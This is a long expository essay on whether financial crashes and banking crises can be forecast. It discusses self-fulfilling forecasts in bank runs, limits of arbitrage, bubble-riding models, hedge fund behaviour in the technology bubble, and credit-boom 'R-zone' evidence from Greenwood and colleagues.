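A depositor who doesn't need the money early will wait if she expects more than $1.28 at date 2. She expects that much if she thinks fewer than 56.25% of depositors will withdraw early, and she runs if she thinks more will. A forecast of 25 withdrawals would therefore come true if depositors believed it, and so would a forecast of 100. If an economist whom everyone believes announces that 60 people will withdraw, all 100 will.

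The outcome jumps here too, from 25 to 100, but there are two self-consistent forecasts instead of none. This is because depositors move in the same direction as the forecast, whereas the regulator moved against it. Palacio-Vera makes a related distinction between "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do. He finds that in a group of trackers, a public prediction can be correct even when no correct private one is available, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge.

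Diamond and Dybvig list "a negative government forecast" among the things that might set off a bank run, along with a bad earnings report and even sunspots. Diamond adds that a newspaper story could start a run even if many depositors knew it was wrong, because they might expect others to act on it. But news can start a run on its own only if nearly all depositors see it and believe that others have seen it.

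Whether a warning is dangerous depends on the rules protecting depositors. Suppose the bank credibly promises to stop paying out after 25 withdrawals. Anyone who waits gets $1.81 whatever the others do, so nobody has a reason to run, and the forecast of 100 withdrawals is false. Deposit insurance also removes the reason to run. But Diamond and Dybvig point out that any firm can face a run if it finances illiquid assets with very short-term borrowing. Investment banks like Lehman did this on a large scale, mostly without insured deposits, so an official warning about one of them in 2008 could well have been self-fulfilling.

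Kopec begins his article with an economist whose worthless theory predicts that Smith's bank will fail. She publishes the prediction, the customers panic, and the bank fails. Her correct prediction is no evidence for the theory, because the bank would have failed after her announcement whether or not the theory was true. When publication influences an outcome without settling it, a correct prediction can become either stronger or weaker evidence. Kopec imagines small elections in which the predicted result is three times as likely if the analyst's hypothesis is true as if it is false. Once she announces her prediction, this ratio becomes 2, 4 or 3/4, depending on how the voters respond. At 3/4, a correct prediction counts against her hypothesis. Fama's proposal to check the whole record of anyone who predicts crashes is sensible, but even a perfect record of predicting bank failures might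 show only that customers acted on the predictions.

### From two outcomes to one

Diamond and Dybvig do not explain which of the two outcomes will happen. According to the course notes *Lecture 3*, the economist Gary Gorton objected that the model is "empirically vacuous" and untestable if sunspots can decide the outcome. For the same reason, a forecaster using the model can say only that the bank is vulnerable.

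In 1998, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed how to get a single outcome from a model of speculators who attack a fixed exchange rate. In the usual version, everyone knows the central bank's exact strength, and when that strength is moderate, an attack and the absence of one are both self-consistent outcomes. Morris and Shin let each speculator observe the bank's strength with a small private error. However small the errors are, only one outcome remains at each level of strength.

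In a simplified version, the central bank gives up once a fraction θ of speculators sell. Selling costs each speculator $1 and returns $4 if the attack succeeds, so a speculator sells if she thinks the chance of success is above 25%. If everybody knew θ and it lay between 0 and 1, all of them might sell or none might.

Now suppose each trader sees θ with a small error. Those who see a figure well below zero sell, because they know the currency will collapse whatever the others do. Someone who sees a slightly higher figure knows that many others may have seen one low enough to make them sell, so she sells too. The same reasoning then extends to higher and higher figures. Similar reasoning extends downward from the highest figures, where traders refuse to sell. The two meet at a single cutoff, and traders sell only if they see a figure below it.

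The cutoff θ* follows from the choice facing a speculator whose figure puts her exactly on the border between selling and not selling. She doesn't know how her figure ranks among the others', so she thinks any fraction of them, from none to all, is equally likely to have seen lower figures and be selling. The attack succeeds if at least a fraction θ* of them sell, and she gives this a probability of 1 − θ*. She is indifferent when that probability is 25%, so θ* is 0.75. The currency falls if θ is below 0.75 and survives if it is above. An economist who could measure θ could now forecast the attack from the central bank's strength rather than from sunspots.

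But the result depends on people having different information, and a published forecast is shared information. Morris and Shin later showed that both outcomes become possible again if a public signal is precise enough compared with what people know privately. A vague official remark may therefore do little harm, while an exact and authoritative figure for θ could again let expectations alone decide the outcome. So the economist's forecast may be good only as long as she doesn't publish it, or publishes it so vaguely that speculators still rely on their own information.

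### What the formula could still forecast

Lucas can't have thought that people's reactions spoil every forecast, since his own macroeconomics assumes otherwise. The work of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon led to John Muth's theory of rational expectations in 1961, on which Lucas built. In a rational-expectations model, people believe the same forecast that the model produces, and it still comes true on average. (Modigliani and Simon, oddly enough, both disliked the theory.)

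His argument about the formula works because the formula predicts a change in price. In the earlier example, a share trades at 100 when everyone learns that it will be worth 80 next Monday. The price drops at once to about 80 and is still there on Monday. The forecast "80 next Monday" therefore remains correct, and only the forecast of a 20-point fall between today and Monday turns out false.

Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem also covers that forecast. Let F be the predicted percentage change in the price over the coming week. If traders believe any F that differs from the return they require, which is about 0.1% a week, they will buy or sell until today's price has adjusted to remove the difference. The only self-consistent forecast is therefore a rise of about 0.1%. This result is consistent with Lucas's argument, because a correct public forecast of the average change exists, but it is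 a forecast of a small rise rather than a crash.

In Kopec's terms, the forecast of the dated fall is strongly reflexive only if traders believe it completely. If they half trust it, the price drops to 90 today and falls the other ten points by Monday. A formula that nobody fully trusts could keep working for a while, though each success would lead more traders to believe it and leave less of the next fall to predict.

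A published forecast of a banking crisis can make the crisis less likely, if banks respond by raising capital, or certain, if depositors run. Lucas could fairly reply that a drop in a bank's share price today might frighten its depositors today, so the crisis would also come earlier than forecast. The economist would then be wrong about the week but right that the bank would fail, although her forecast might have caused the failure.

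The Lucas critique of 1976 is an earlier, separate argument. Perdomo writes that the problem of predictions that change what they predict lies at the heart of the critique, but Lucas was writing about policy. He argued that a statistical regularity reflects how people behave under the existing policy, so it may change when the government adopts a new policy that relies on it.

Suppose that fast growth in bank lending has usually come before crises, and a regulator caps it. Borrowers may then turn to lenders outside the banking system, so that slow growth in bank lending is no longer a sign of safety. If policy stayed the same, the pattern could still hold for years after it was published. Lucas accepted in 1976 that the large economic models of the time could forecast well over short periods. He objected that they were no guide to the effects of a new policy, and he proposed building better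 models of how people decide. In 2009 he said that no model, however good, would ever forecast sudden falls in asset prices.

The 2009 argument covers only public knowledge, so it doesn't rule out a secret formula. Grunberg and Modigliani's private predictions change nothing because nobody hears them. A fund with a secret formula is slightly different, because its own selling pushes the price down and may alert others. If it sells little, the crash can still come roughly on time, but the fund also earns little. An economist who doesn't want to trade could lodge dated forecasts with a notary in sealed envelopes, to be opened after the dates have passed. The forecasts would be no use as warnings, but they would give Fama the track record he asks for without giving traders anything to act on, at least until the first few forecasts proved right and people began bidding for the formula.

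## Why might a foreseeable crash not be traded away?

When Lucas's traders learn that a share is about to fall, its price drops at once. This requires some of them to keep selling until the price reflects the full expected fall, and Lucas assumes they will. Milton Friedman in 1953 and Fama in 1965 had defended this assumption, arguing that well-informed speculators would correct mistaken prices even if many other investors were foolish. But research and trading cost money, and a trader who is right about a share can go broke before it falls.

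### Paying for research

Somebody has to find out that a share is overpriced before trading can correct its price. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that this creates a paradox. Suppose it costs $1 million to go through a bank's loans and work out what its shares are worth. If the share price already reflected everything the research would reveal, nobody would pay for it, because anyone could read the same information from the price for free. But if nobody did the research, the price couldn't reflect it, and the first person to do it would make a profit.

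Their model, which extends an earlier one by Lucas himself, settles somewhere in between. Some traders pay to learn part of an asset's future return, and their trading moves the price. The rest see only the price. When it rises, they can't tell whether informed traders are buying or fewer shares happen to be for sale, and this uncertainty allows the informed traders to earn back what they spent. More traders pay for the information until it is no longer worth its cost. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solve exactly, the fraction of the information that the price then fails to reveal is

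(e²ᵃᶜ − 1)/n.

Here c is the cost of the information, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the quality of the research, defined as the variance of the part of the return that it can predict divided by the variance of the part that it can't. If n is 1 and a times c is 0.05, the price reveals about 89% of what the informed traders know. Doubling the cost of the information lowers this to 78%. Extra random trading hides the informed traders better, so more people buy the information, and the price ends up exactly as informative as before.

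Grossman and Stiglitz wrote that they wanted to "redefine the Efficient Markets notion, not destroy it", and their argument supports only a modest revision. A fund with $1 billion to invest can justify a $1 million study if it raises the fund's return by a tenth of a percentage point. So the paradox explains small pricing errors, but not why a share worth 60 would trade at 100. It also does little to weaken Lucas's argument about the formula, since a published formula costs almost nothing to use, although working out which of the many published formulas was reliable could be expensive.

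### Being right too early

Larger errors can survive because betting against them is risky. Suppose a trader correctly believes that a share trading at 100 is worth only 60. She borrows one share and sells it. Her broker keeps the 100 as security, along with 50 of her own money, and requires the account to hold at least 130% of the share's current price. The 150 in the account is enough until the price passes about 115. The broker then asks for more money (a margin call). If she has none, the broker uses the account to buy the share back at 115 and returns the remaining 35. She loses 15, though she would have made 40 if she could have held the position until the price fell to 60.

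Now suppose the price reaches 150 before it falls to 60. At the peak her account has to hold 195, so she must add 45. If she has that money, she makes 40 on a total of 95. But she doesn't know how high the price will go.

| Highest price before the fall to 60 | Own money she needs to keep the trade open | Return on that money |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 50 | 80% |
| 150 | 95 | 42% |
| 200 | 160 | 25% |
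| 300 | 290 | 14% |

If the fall takes three years, a return of 42% is only about 12% a year, before interest and the fee for borrowing the share. If the short seller knew that the price would fall next Monday, she would need only enough money to keep her position open for a week. Lucas's formula would give her such a date. Most real warnings are only that prices are too high, so traders have much less reason to act on them immediately.

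A trade that is certain to make money in the end can still fail if the trader runs out of cash first. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) imagine two identical contracts on German government bonds, one trading at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys the first and sells the second will gain 5,000 marks when the prices meet. But he must first deposit 6,500 marks, and if the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000, he must immediately find another 5,000. If he can't, he has to close the trade at a loss.

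He is probably also investing other people's money. His clients don't understand the trade in detail, so when he reports a loss they can't tell whether he was unlucky or incompetent. It's reasonable for them to trust him less and withdraw some of their money. The short seller has the same problem. At a price of 150 she has lost 50 of her 95, or 53%. Her clients see this loss, even though from that point the trade would earn 90 rather than 40.

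Shleifer and Vishny give a numerical example in which frightened investors have pushed the price of an asset worth 1.00 down to 0.90, and specialists have put all their money into it. The investors then become more frightened. If the specialists could replace the money they lose, the price would fall to 0.80. They can't, and their clients also withdraw some of what is left, so the price falls to 0.76. Anyone who buys at that price will earn 31%, compared with 11% at 0.90, yet the specialists are selling. The withdrawals cause little of the fall, since the price would have dropped to 0.77 if the clients had merely refused to put in more money.

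Some funds forbid clients to withdraw for a year or more, but clients dislike this because it can leave them stuck with a bad manager. *Hedge funds signaling and optimal lockup* fits a model to hedge fund data and finds that such restrictions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Managers of new funds still give up about 1.5 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation.

Rich outsiders who invest their own money could in principle trade against the mispricing. Shleifer and Vishny answer that these markets are specialized and that by the time a price is very wrong, most people who understand the market have already committed all their money. This is plausible for an obscure kind of bond, but less so for the shares of famous technology companies, which thousands of wealthy people follow.

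Investors who foresee a crash may still be unable to sell short. Many funds have rules against it, and short sellers have to find somebody willing to lend them the shares. Pessimists who can't borrow a share can only avoid it, so its price depends on the optimists. In March 2000, the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public and promised to give the rest to its own shareholders later in the year. Each 3Com share came with a right to about one and a half Palm shares, which were worth about $143 at the end of the first day, yet the 3Com share itself closed at about $82. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) found that Palm shares were very hard and expensive to borrow, so few people could profit from the obvious mispricing.

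### Riding the bubble

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) argues that informed traders may prefer to let a bubble grow even when they can sell freely and together have enough money to end it at any time. Unlike models of the rational bubbles discussed earlier, this one includes over-optimistic investors who lose money to the informed traders.

In the model, share prices first rise quickly for a good reason, such as a new technology. At some point that reason no longer justifies the rise, but the optimists keep buying and prices keep rising as fast as before. The informed traders find this out one after another. Each one then knows that the shares are overpriced, but she doesn't know whether she is among the first to notice or the last. The optimists can absorb some selling, but the price collapses once a certain fraction of the informed traders have sold.

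Here is an example with invented numbers. The price grows at a rate of 50% a year, while the value of the shares grows at 5%, the same rate as bonds. It takes two years for all the informed traders to find out, and the price collapses when 80% of them have sold. In any year, there is roughly a 10% chance that the good news runs out. A trader who stays in the market for another month gains about 3.75% more than she would in bonds, unless the price collapses. She should therefore stay as long as

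(chance of a collapse this month) × (loss if it comes) < 3.75%.

With these numbers, every trader in the model waits ten months after finding out and then sells. During the first five months she is in no danger, because even if she was the last to find out, too few of the others will have sold to cause a collapse. After that, the risk of a collapse and the loss it would cause both rise. By the tenth month, the chance of a collapse is 5.6% a month and the loss would be about 67%. Her expected loss is therefore 3.75% a month, so she sells.

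The first trader to find out therefore sells ten months after the good news ran out. The others sell in the order they found out. After 29 months, 80% of them have sold and the price falls by two-thirds. By then every informed trader has known for at least five months that the shares were overpriced. The first sellers miss most of the last year and a half of gains, and the last fifth to find out still hold their shares when the price collapses.

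In the model of currency crises, traders reason backward from the final collapse and attack earlier. Traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model also try to sell before each other, but a bubble that bursts earlier is smaller, and traders still holding the asset when it bursts lose less, so at some point it is no longer worth selling earlier.

The size of the bubble depends on how long the news takes to spread. If all the informed traders found out within six months instead of two years, the price would fall by only 18%. If they all found out at once, there would be no bubble. Lucas's published formula resembles this last case because every trader learns about the fall at the same moment and knows that the others have too. So Abreu and Brunnermeier's model doesn't refute his argument about public forecasts, but it does show that a crash need not happen early just because every informed trader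 privately expects one.

A public warning might bring the crash forward by giving traders a moment to sell together, even if it told them nothing new about the value of the shares. But in the model traders may also ignore such a warning. If some of them sell and the price holds, everyone learns that fewer traders were ready to sell than they had feared. Even those who had already left the market then buy back in, which makes a crash less likely for a while.

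The model's main weakness is that selling has no effect on the price until the bubble collapses. In a real market, traders would see the price weaken as others sold and could guess how many had already sold. Abreu and Brunnermeier believe their main results would hold in a more realistic version, but they don't prove it.

### What hedge funds did in 1999

Technology shares let researchers see what well-informed traders do in practice. In the two years to March 2000, the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales quadrupled in value, then lost more than half of those gains by the end of 2000. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the holdings of 53 hedge fund managers. Hedge funds are private funds for wealthy investors and institutions, and the funds are free to borrow and sell short. Brunnermeier and Nagel took the managers'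 names from lists published before 1998 to avoid picking only those who later did well.

The funds were invested in technology shares rather than betting against them. In March 2000 these highly priced shares made up 31% of the funds' share portfolios but only 21% of the market. The funds had raised their proportion from 16% to 29% in the third quarter of 1999, just before the last and steepest part of the rise. The regulatory filings that Brunnermeier and Nagel used don't include short sales, which could have cancelled out these holdings, so the two researchers also studied the funds' returns. The returns rose and fell with technology shares, as they would if the funds were exposed to them.

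Restrictions on short selling can't explain this. A fund that can't sell a stock short can still decline to own it, and these funds gave technology stocks more weight than the market did. Funds specializing in short selling managed only 0.3% of all hedge fund money, and even they didn't bet heavily against technology stocks until the second half of 1999.

Brunnermeier and Nagel argue that the managers knew the prices were too high, because they tended to get out of each company in time. On average the funds held 0.54% of a technology company's shares one quarter before its price peaked, and 0.40% at the end of the quarter in which it peaked. Their technology shares beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, while their other shares did no better than average. This fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's story well, but the data cover only twelve quarters, and Brunnermeier and Nagel warn that skill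 is hard to separate from luck over such a short period.

Two funds show the choice that managers faced. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy technology shares. His clients withdrew about a quarter of one fund's assets in the last three months of 1999, even though he had extended the notice period from three months to six. In March 2000, the month technology shares peaked, he announced that he was closing the fund. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the Quantum Fund for George Soros, bet against internet shares too early in 1999 and then bought them heavily. New money came in, but he held the shares too long and resigned in April 2000. He said the fund had misjudged how close the boom was to its end.

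The hedge funds in the study owned about 0.3% of American shares, so hedge funds were too small to have caused the boom. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) covers a much wider group of investors. It finds that institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did until March 2000. Institutions then sold together while individuals bought faster than before, much as the model predicts.

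### When almost nobody expects a crash

Druckenmiller knew he was taking a risk, but in *A Crisis of Beliefs* (2018), Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer argue that most investors before 2008 didn't realize they were taking one. People judge risks partly by what comes easily to mind. After years of rising house prices, few investors were thinking about a collapse, so most treated the small risk of one as if it were zero.

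Suppose a mortgage bond will pay 100 with a probability of 95% and 60 with a probability of 5%. It is worth 98, but investors who ignore the bad outcome will pay 100. The price is only 2% too high, so hardly anyone would bother to bet against it. But a bank that considers the bond perfectly safe might buy it with 97 of borrowed money and 3 of its own. If the chance of the bad outcome later rises to 25%, the bond will be worth 90, and the bank will have lost more than three times what it put in. A very small error in prices can therefore accompany a large danger of a financial crisis, and an economist who noticed the borrowing could warn of the crisis without claiming to beat the market.

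Saying that investors ignored the risk of a crash may be a little strong. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi et al., 2008) describes an August 2005 report in which Lehman Brothers analysts considered what would happen if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. They estimated that pools of risky mortgages would lose about 17%, but gave this scenario a probability of only 5%. House prices later fell by more than a quarter.

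Investors who don't take a danger seriously probably won't believe a published forecast of it either, so the crash can still come on the predicted date. More investors would believe the formula behind it after each correct forecast, but major financial crises are rare, so it might take decades for investors to trust it.

### No free lunch

Defenders of efficient markets reply that most professional fund managers fail to beat the market after fees, which would be surprising if prices were often badly wrong. We usually learn who made a fortune from a crash only afterwards, and like Fama's celebrated forecasters, these people may just have been lucky. If 1,000 managers each had an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 would do so five years in a row by luck.

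This reply treats as one the two questions that Thaler separated in his conversation with Fama. In *A Survey of Behavioral Finance* (2003), Nicholas Barberis and Thaler call the two claims "prices are right" and "no free lunch", where a free lunch is a reliable abnormal return. There is no free lunch if prices are right, but there can also be none when they are wrong. For example, the short seller may be wise not to short a share that trades at 100 when it is worth 60. The poor record of fund managers is therefore good evidence that free lunches are rare, but much weaker evidence that prices are right.

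The defenders could also argue that an investor who thinks technology shares are overpriced doesn't have to sell them short. She can own something else, and then no broker will ask her for more money. If overpricing were common and easy to recognize, patient investors should do noticeably better by avoiding it. The limits of arbitrage don't fully answer this argument, but even avoiding overpriced shares depends on timing. An investor who avoided the most highly priced Nasdaq shares from the start of 1998 missed a fourfold rise, and at the end of 2000, after the crash, those shares were still worth more than at the start of 1998.

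## Have crises and crashes followed forecastable patterns?

In the models just described, informed traders can foresee a crash and still let it happen. We can use historical data to answer two separate questions about whether anyone could have foreseen past crises. The first is whether banking crises came at times that an observer could have identified beforehand. Lucas's argument barely applies to this question, because nobody trades banking crises directly. The second is whether investors lost money on average at those times, which they shouldn't have in an efficient market.

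Tim Geithner, who helped manage the American financial crisis of 2008 and later became Treasury Secretary, wrote that crises "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". Hank Paulson, who was Treasury Secretary in 2008, called them unpredictable in cause, timing and severity. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) quotes both men and argues that they were wrong.

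### Credit booms and banking crises

The idea that crises grow out of lending booms is older than the efficient-market hypothesis. Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger developed its best-known modern version in the 1970s. Easy credit pushes up asset prices, and higher prices make borrowers look safer, so lenders lend more until something disappoints them.

It is hard to test whether crises can be forecast, because they are rare. To get enough cases, Schularick and Taylor (2012), in *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, collected data for 14 countries back to 1870. They found that credit growth helps to predict crises, but the effect is modest. If credit grows one standard deviation faster than usual in a year, the chance of a crisis over the next five years rises by 2.8 percentage points. Greenwood and colleagues got almost the same figure when they repeated the test on their own data, which cover 42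 countries from 1950 to 2016. If crises were no more predictable than this, Geithner and Paulson would be roughly right that crises cannot be forecast.

But an average effect can hide a much stronger one at the extremes. Greenwood and colleagues looked for crises that followed fast growth in both debt and asset prices, and they defined a "red zone", or R-zone, for each of two sectors:

- A country is in the business R-zone if the growth of business debt relative to GDP over three years is in the top fifth of all the country-years in the data, and the growth of share prices after inflation is in the top third. This means that debt has risen by more than about 9% of GDP and share prices by more than about 30%.
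- A country is in the household R-zone if household debt and house prices pass the same two tests. Debt must have risen by more than 7.6% of GDP and house prices by more than about 13.5%.

Their crisis dates come from *Banking Crises Without Panics* (Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2020), which counts a crisis when either bank shares fell more than 30% from their peak and historical accounts describe widespread bank failures, or there was a severe panic among depositors and other short-term lenders. Dating crises takes judgement, and lists differ. This one has British crises beginning in 1973, 1991 and 2008. Another puts the first in 1974 and the last in 2007, and a third includes crises in 1984 and 1995 that the other two omit.

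On the main list, a crisis begins in about 4% of country-years. The table gives the percentage of country-years followed by a crisis, for each R-zone and for countries where debt and prices had both grown at a middling rate.

| Crisis begins within | Business R-zone | Middling business debt and share prices | Household R-zone | Middling household debt and house prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.3 | 4.5 | 14.0 | 3.3 |
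| 2 years | 26.7 | 6.8 | 26.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 years | 45.3 | 8.0 | 36.8 | 3.3 |
| 4 years | 48.0 | 10.2 | 41.2 | 6.7 |

The risk of a crisis is highest when debt and prices rise together. When business debt grew fast but share prices did poorly, a crisis followed within three years in 19% of cases, and some of those countries were probably in trouble already. When share prices boomed but business debt grew slowly, the figure was 11.5%. When house prices boomed but household debt grew little, it was below 3%.

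These crises developed slowly. No country's GDP fell by 2% or more in the year after it was in the business R-zone, but 40% suffered such a fall within four years. An economist watching the R-zone would have had time to warn people, but the economy would have continued to look healthy for a year or more.

As with the earlier probability forecasts, investors can believe this one and still hold bank shares. If there is a 45% chance of a crisis that would halve the price, a share at 100 has to reach 141 within three years when no crisis comes, again ignoring interest and the risk premium. That gain of about 12% a year doesn't seem outlandish in a boom. So the R-zone results contradict the looser claim that crises come without warning, such as Gary Gorton's description of them as "sudden, unpredictable events". Geithner's claim can still be defended because it includes the word "reliably". The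 results don't contradict Lucas unless bank shares failed to earn those extra gains in the booms that didn't end in a crisis.

### Missed crises and false alarms

The 45% figure is less solid because it counts some crises more than once. It comes from 75 country-years in the business R-zone, of which 34 were followed by a crisis within three years. Those 34 country-years preceded only 20 separate crises, because R-zone years tend to come in runs. Denmark, for example, was in the business R-zone in 2005, 2006 and 2007 and had a crisis in 2008, so that one crisis was counted as three successes.

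A rule can also miss most crises even if most of its warnings are correct. The next table compares several versions. The yellow zone, or Y-zone, is a looser test. It requires only that debt growth be in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds.

| Rule | Crises that had a warning in the previous three years | Warnings followed by a crisis within three years | Non-crisis years with no warning in the previous three years |
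|---|---|---|---|
| Both R-zones at once | 16% | 79% | 97% |
| Business R-zone | 40% | 45% | 89% |
| Household R-zone | 48% | 37% | 84% |
| Either R-zone | 64% | 36% | 79% |
| Either Y-zone | 82% | 20% | 41% |

The "either R-zone" rule gave a warning before 64% of crises and before 21% of the years in which no crisis began. A random alarm with the same false-alarm rate would have come before only about 21% of crises. The Y-zone gave a warning before 82% of crises, but a random alarm with its false-alarm rate would have come before 59%. Only a fifth of the Y-zone's warnings were followed by a crisis within three years, compared with about 12% of all country-years, so I wouldn't expect a finance minister to heed them for long.

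Even the better rules explain little of the overall pattern of crises. Statisticians measure this with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a rule accounts for. For a simple yes-or-no warning it is

R² = γ² × q(1 − q) / [p(1 − p)].

Here γ is how much the warning raises the chance of a crisis, q is how often the warning is on, and p is how often a crisis follows overall. For the business R-zone over three years, γ is about 0.34, q is 0.06 and p is 0.12, which gives an R² of only 6%. A crisis is much more likely when the warning is on, but it is on in only one country-year out of 17, and most crises begin without it.

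Of the 50 crises, 18 had no R-zone warning from either sector. Nine of these were near misses that did have a Y-zone warning. Seven of the other nine, including Japan's in 1997 and Portugal's in 2014, came soon after an earlier crisis, when one wouldn't expect a boom.

Some false alarms come from justified lending booms. In *When to Lean against the Wind*, Richter, Schularick and Wachtel point out that credit may grow quickly because an economy's prospects have improved. They studied 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016 and found that the booms that ended in crises tended to come with rising house prices and with banks lending more relative to their deposits. Most measures of the real economy didn't help to tell the two kinds of boom apart, but the current account did. The current account is roughly a country's balance of trade and investment income with the rest of the world.

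Crises also spread across borders. Germany was far from both R-zones in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the data were in one. When Greenwood and colleagues add the share of countries in the R-zone to their model, Germany's estimated chance of a crisis within three years is 37%, and it had one in 2008. But they fitted this model to data that include 2008, when many countries had crises together, so it would be expected to show that crises are global.

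### Would the warnings have worked in advance?

The United States was in the household R-zone from 2002 to 2006. With the global measure included, its estimated chance of a crisis within three years rose from 31% to 51% over that period. The crisis list dates the American crisis to 2007, so the warnings of 2002 and 2003 were false alarms under the three-year rule. An official who had acted on them would have appeared to be wrong for several years.

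The cutoffs for "fast" growth depend on data up to 2012, so nobody in 2002 could have calculated these exact figures. Greenwood and colleagues therefore reran the test with cutoffs based only on the data available in each year from 1973 on. In the main version, being in the business R-zone raises the chance of a crisis within three years by 38 percentage points, and being in the household R-zone raises it by 30. With the backward-looking cutoffs, these increases fall to 34 and 24 points.

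They also repeated the analysis with data ending in 2000, to check whether the results depended on the 2008 crisis. The business result barely changed, and the household result was stronger than in the full data. When they also recalculated the cutoffs from the data before 2000, the results weakened somewhat, because a country could then enter the R-zone after a milder boom. The household signal also weakened in the years just before 2008, since each new year of data added warnings and no crises. An economist who updated her estimates every year would therefore have been losing confidence in the rule shortly before the 2008 crisis, when it performed best.

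These checks address the choice of cutoffs better than the choice of what to measure. The study came out long after 2008, when economists already knew that debt and house prices had mattered. But Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe had shown in 2002, using data from 34 countries between 1970 and 1999, that fast growth in credit and asset prices predicted banking crises. This is a good defence of the study's choice of measures. It is also a problem for anyone who stretches Lucas's argument from prices to crises, because the basic method was public six years before Lehman failed and the crisis still happened. Presumably few traders believed in the method, and it gave them no date on which to sell.

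In the simplest version of the test, the business R-zone raises the three-year chance of a crisis by 34 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 54 points. The predictions stop in 2012, so the study can't show how the rule has performed since its publication.

Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel, however, tested in 2009 whether conditions in 2006 could explain which of 107 countries the crisis hit hardest, and found that most of the commonly cited causes explained little. They became sceptical of early-warning systems in general, since these have to get the timing right as well as the country. Their result does not directly contradict the R-zone, because they were explaining the severity of a slump rather than the start of a banking crisis, and they left out contagion between countries. Without contagion, they could not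 account for a slump in a country like Germany, which had no boom of its own. Still, anyone who thinks 2008 was easy to foresee should be able to explain why the usual causes did so poorly in their test.

Studies disagree on whether machine learning predicts crises better than standard statistical models. Kristina Bluwstein and her co-authors reported in 2020 that most of the machine learning models they tried beat a standard statistical model at predicting crises outside the data used to fit them. Credit growth and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates were the most useful signals. In 2019, Johannes Beutel and his co-authors had found that machine learning models fitted past crises extremely well but predicted worse than the standard model when each forecast could use only earlier data. With so few crises to learn from, these models can easily fit quirks of past crises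 that don't help predict new ones.

### Bank shares after credit booms

The R-zone also predicts falls of more than 30% in bank shares. Average returns are needed to determine whether shareholders earned enough in the other booms to make up for these crashes.

Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, studied bank credit and bank share returns in 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012. They found that after a rapid expansion of bank credit, bank shares were more likely to crash and returned less on average over the next one to three years. After expansions above the 95th percentile, the predicted return on bank shares over three years was 37.3% below the return on a safe investment. The effect was especially strong when share prices were high relative to dividends.

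In the earlier example, bank shares needed to reach 141 in the good case to compensate investors for a 45% chance of losing half their money. Baron and Xiong's result implies that actual gains fell far short of that. Investors who held bank shares after these expansions took more risk than usual and earned a negative risk premium.

Even allowing for the joint-hypothesis problem, a risk premium can't easily explain this. The premium would have to be strongly negative, which would make sense for an asset that acts as insurance, but bank shares do worst in bad times. Baron and Xiong conclude that shareholders were too optimistic and neglected the risk of a crash. Limits on short selling don't explain it either, because investors could avoid bank shares by owning something else.

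Bad luck is a more serious alternative. Credit booms tend to happen in many countries at once, so there may have been only a handful of independent cases. Suppose there were five worldwide booms, and investors correctly gave each a 20% chance of ending in disaster. Three or more would still end that way about 6% of the time, and a researcher looking back would find that bank shares had done predictably badly. This is unlikely but can't be dismissed.

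If the result holds up, it contradicts part of what Lucas said. It doesn't supply the formula he called impossible, because a shortfall of 37% over three years comes to about a quarter of one percent a week, and nobody could have used that to name the week in which bank shares would collapse. But Lucas thought the formula impossible because he believed prices already reflect public information, and the amount of bank lending is public. The result is stronger evidence against his second claim, that the exceptions to efficiency are too small to matter for macroeconomics. Badly overpriced bank shares during the largest credit booms do matter, because they let banks raise capital cheaply, and shareholders who see no danger won't press managers to be careful.

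### Industries whose prices doubled

Fama's challenge was about share prices generally, and Greenwood and colleagues took it up in *Bubbles for Fama*. They searched American industries since 1928 for run-ups in which shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude mere recoveries, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. They found 40 run-ups and checked whether each was followed by a crash, defined as a fall of 40% or more from a later peak within the next two years.

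A crash followed in 21 of the 40 cases. The table shows how the chance of a crash depended on the size of the rise, with similar figures for industries in other countries.

| Rise over two years, both in itself and relative to the market | Crash within two years, United States | Crash within two years, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
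| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Volatile shares crash more often, but a price run-up raised the chance of a crash well beyond what past volatility would suggest. It did not similarly raise the chance of further large gains.

Fama was mostly right about average returns, though. In the 21 cases that crashed, the shares lost an average of 42% over the two years after the run-up. In the other 19, they gained an average of 46%. An investor who bought after every run-up would therefore have roughly broken even, as would one who bought the whole market on the same dates. An investor who sold every industry whose shares had doubled would have missed gains such as those in health care, where shares doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for the next three years.

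Breaking even over two years is a poor result for risky shares, since Treasury bills would have earned about 10%. The industries did no worse than the market, but the market also did badly, and with only 40 cases the shortfall against bills could easily be chance. After rises of 150% or more, the industries returned 28% less than bills over two years. That looks more like the predictable decline Fama asked for, but there were only 15 cases, and the statistical evidence is marginal.

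Timing was hard even for someone who correctly picked the industries that would crash. Prices in those industries peaked about six months after first doubling and rose another 30% in that time, which would have caused losses for anyone who had sold them short.

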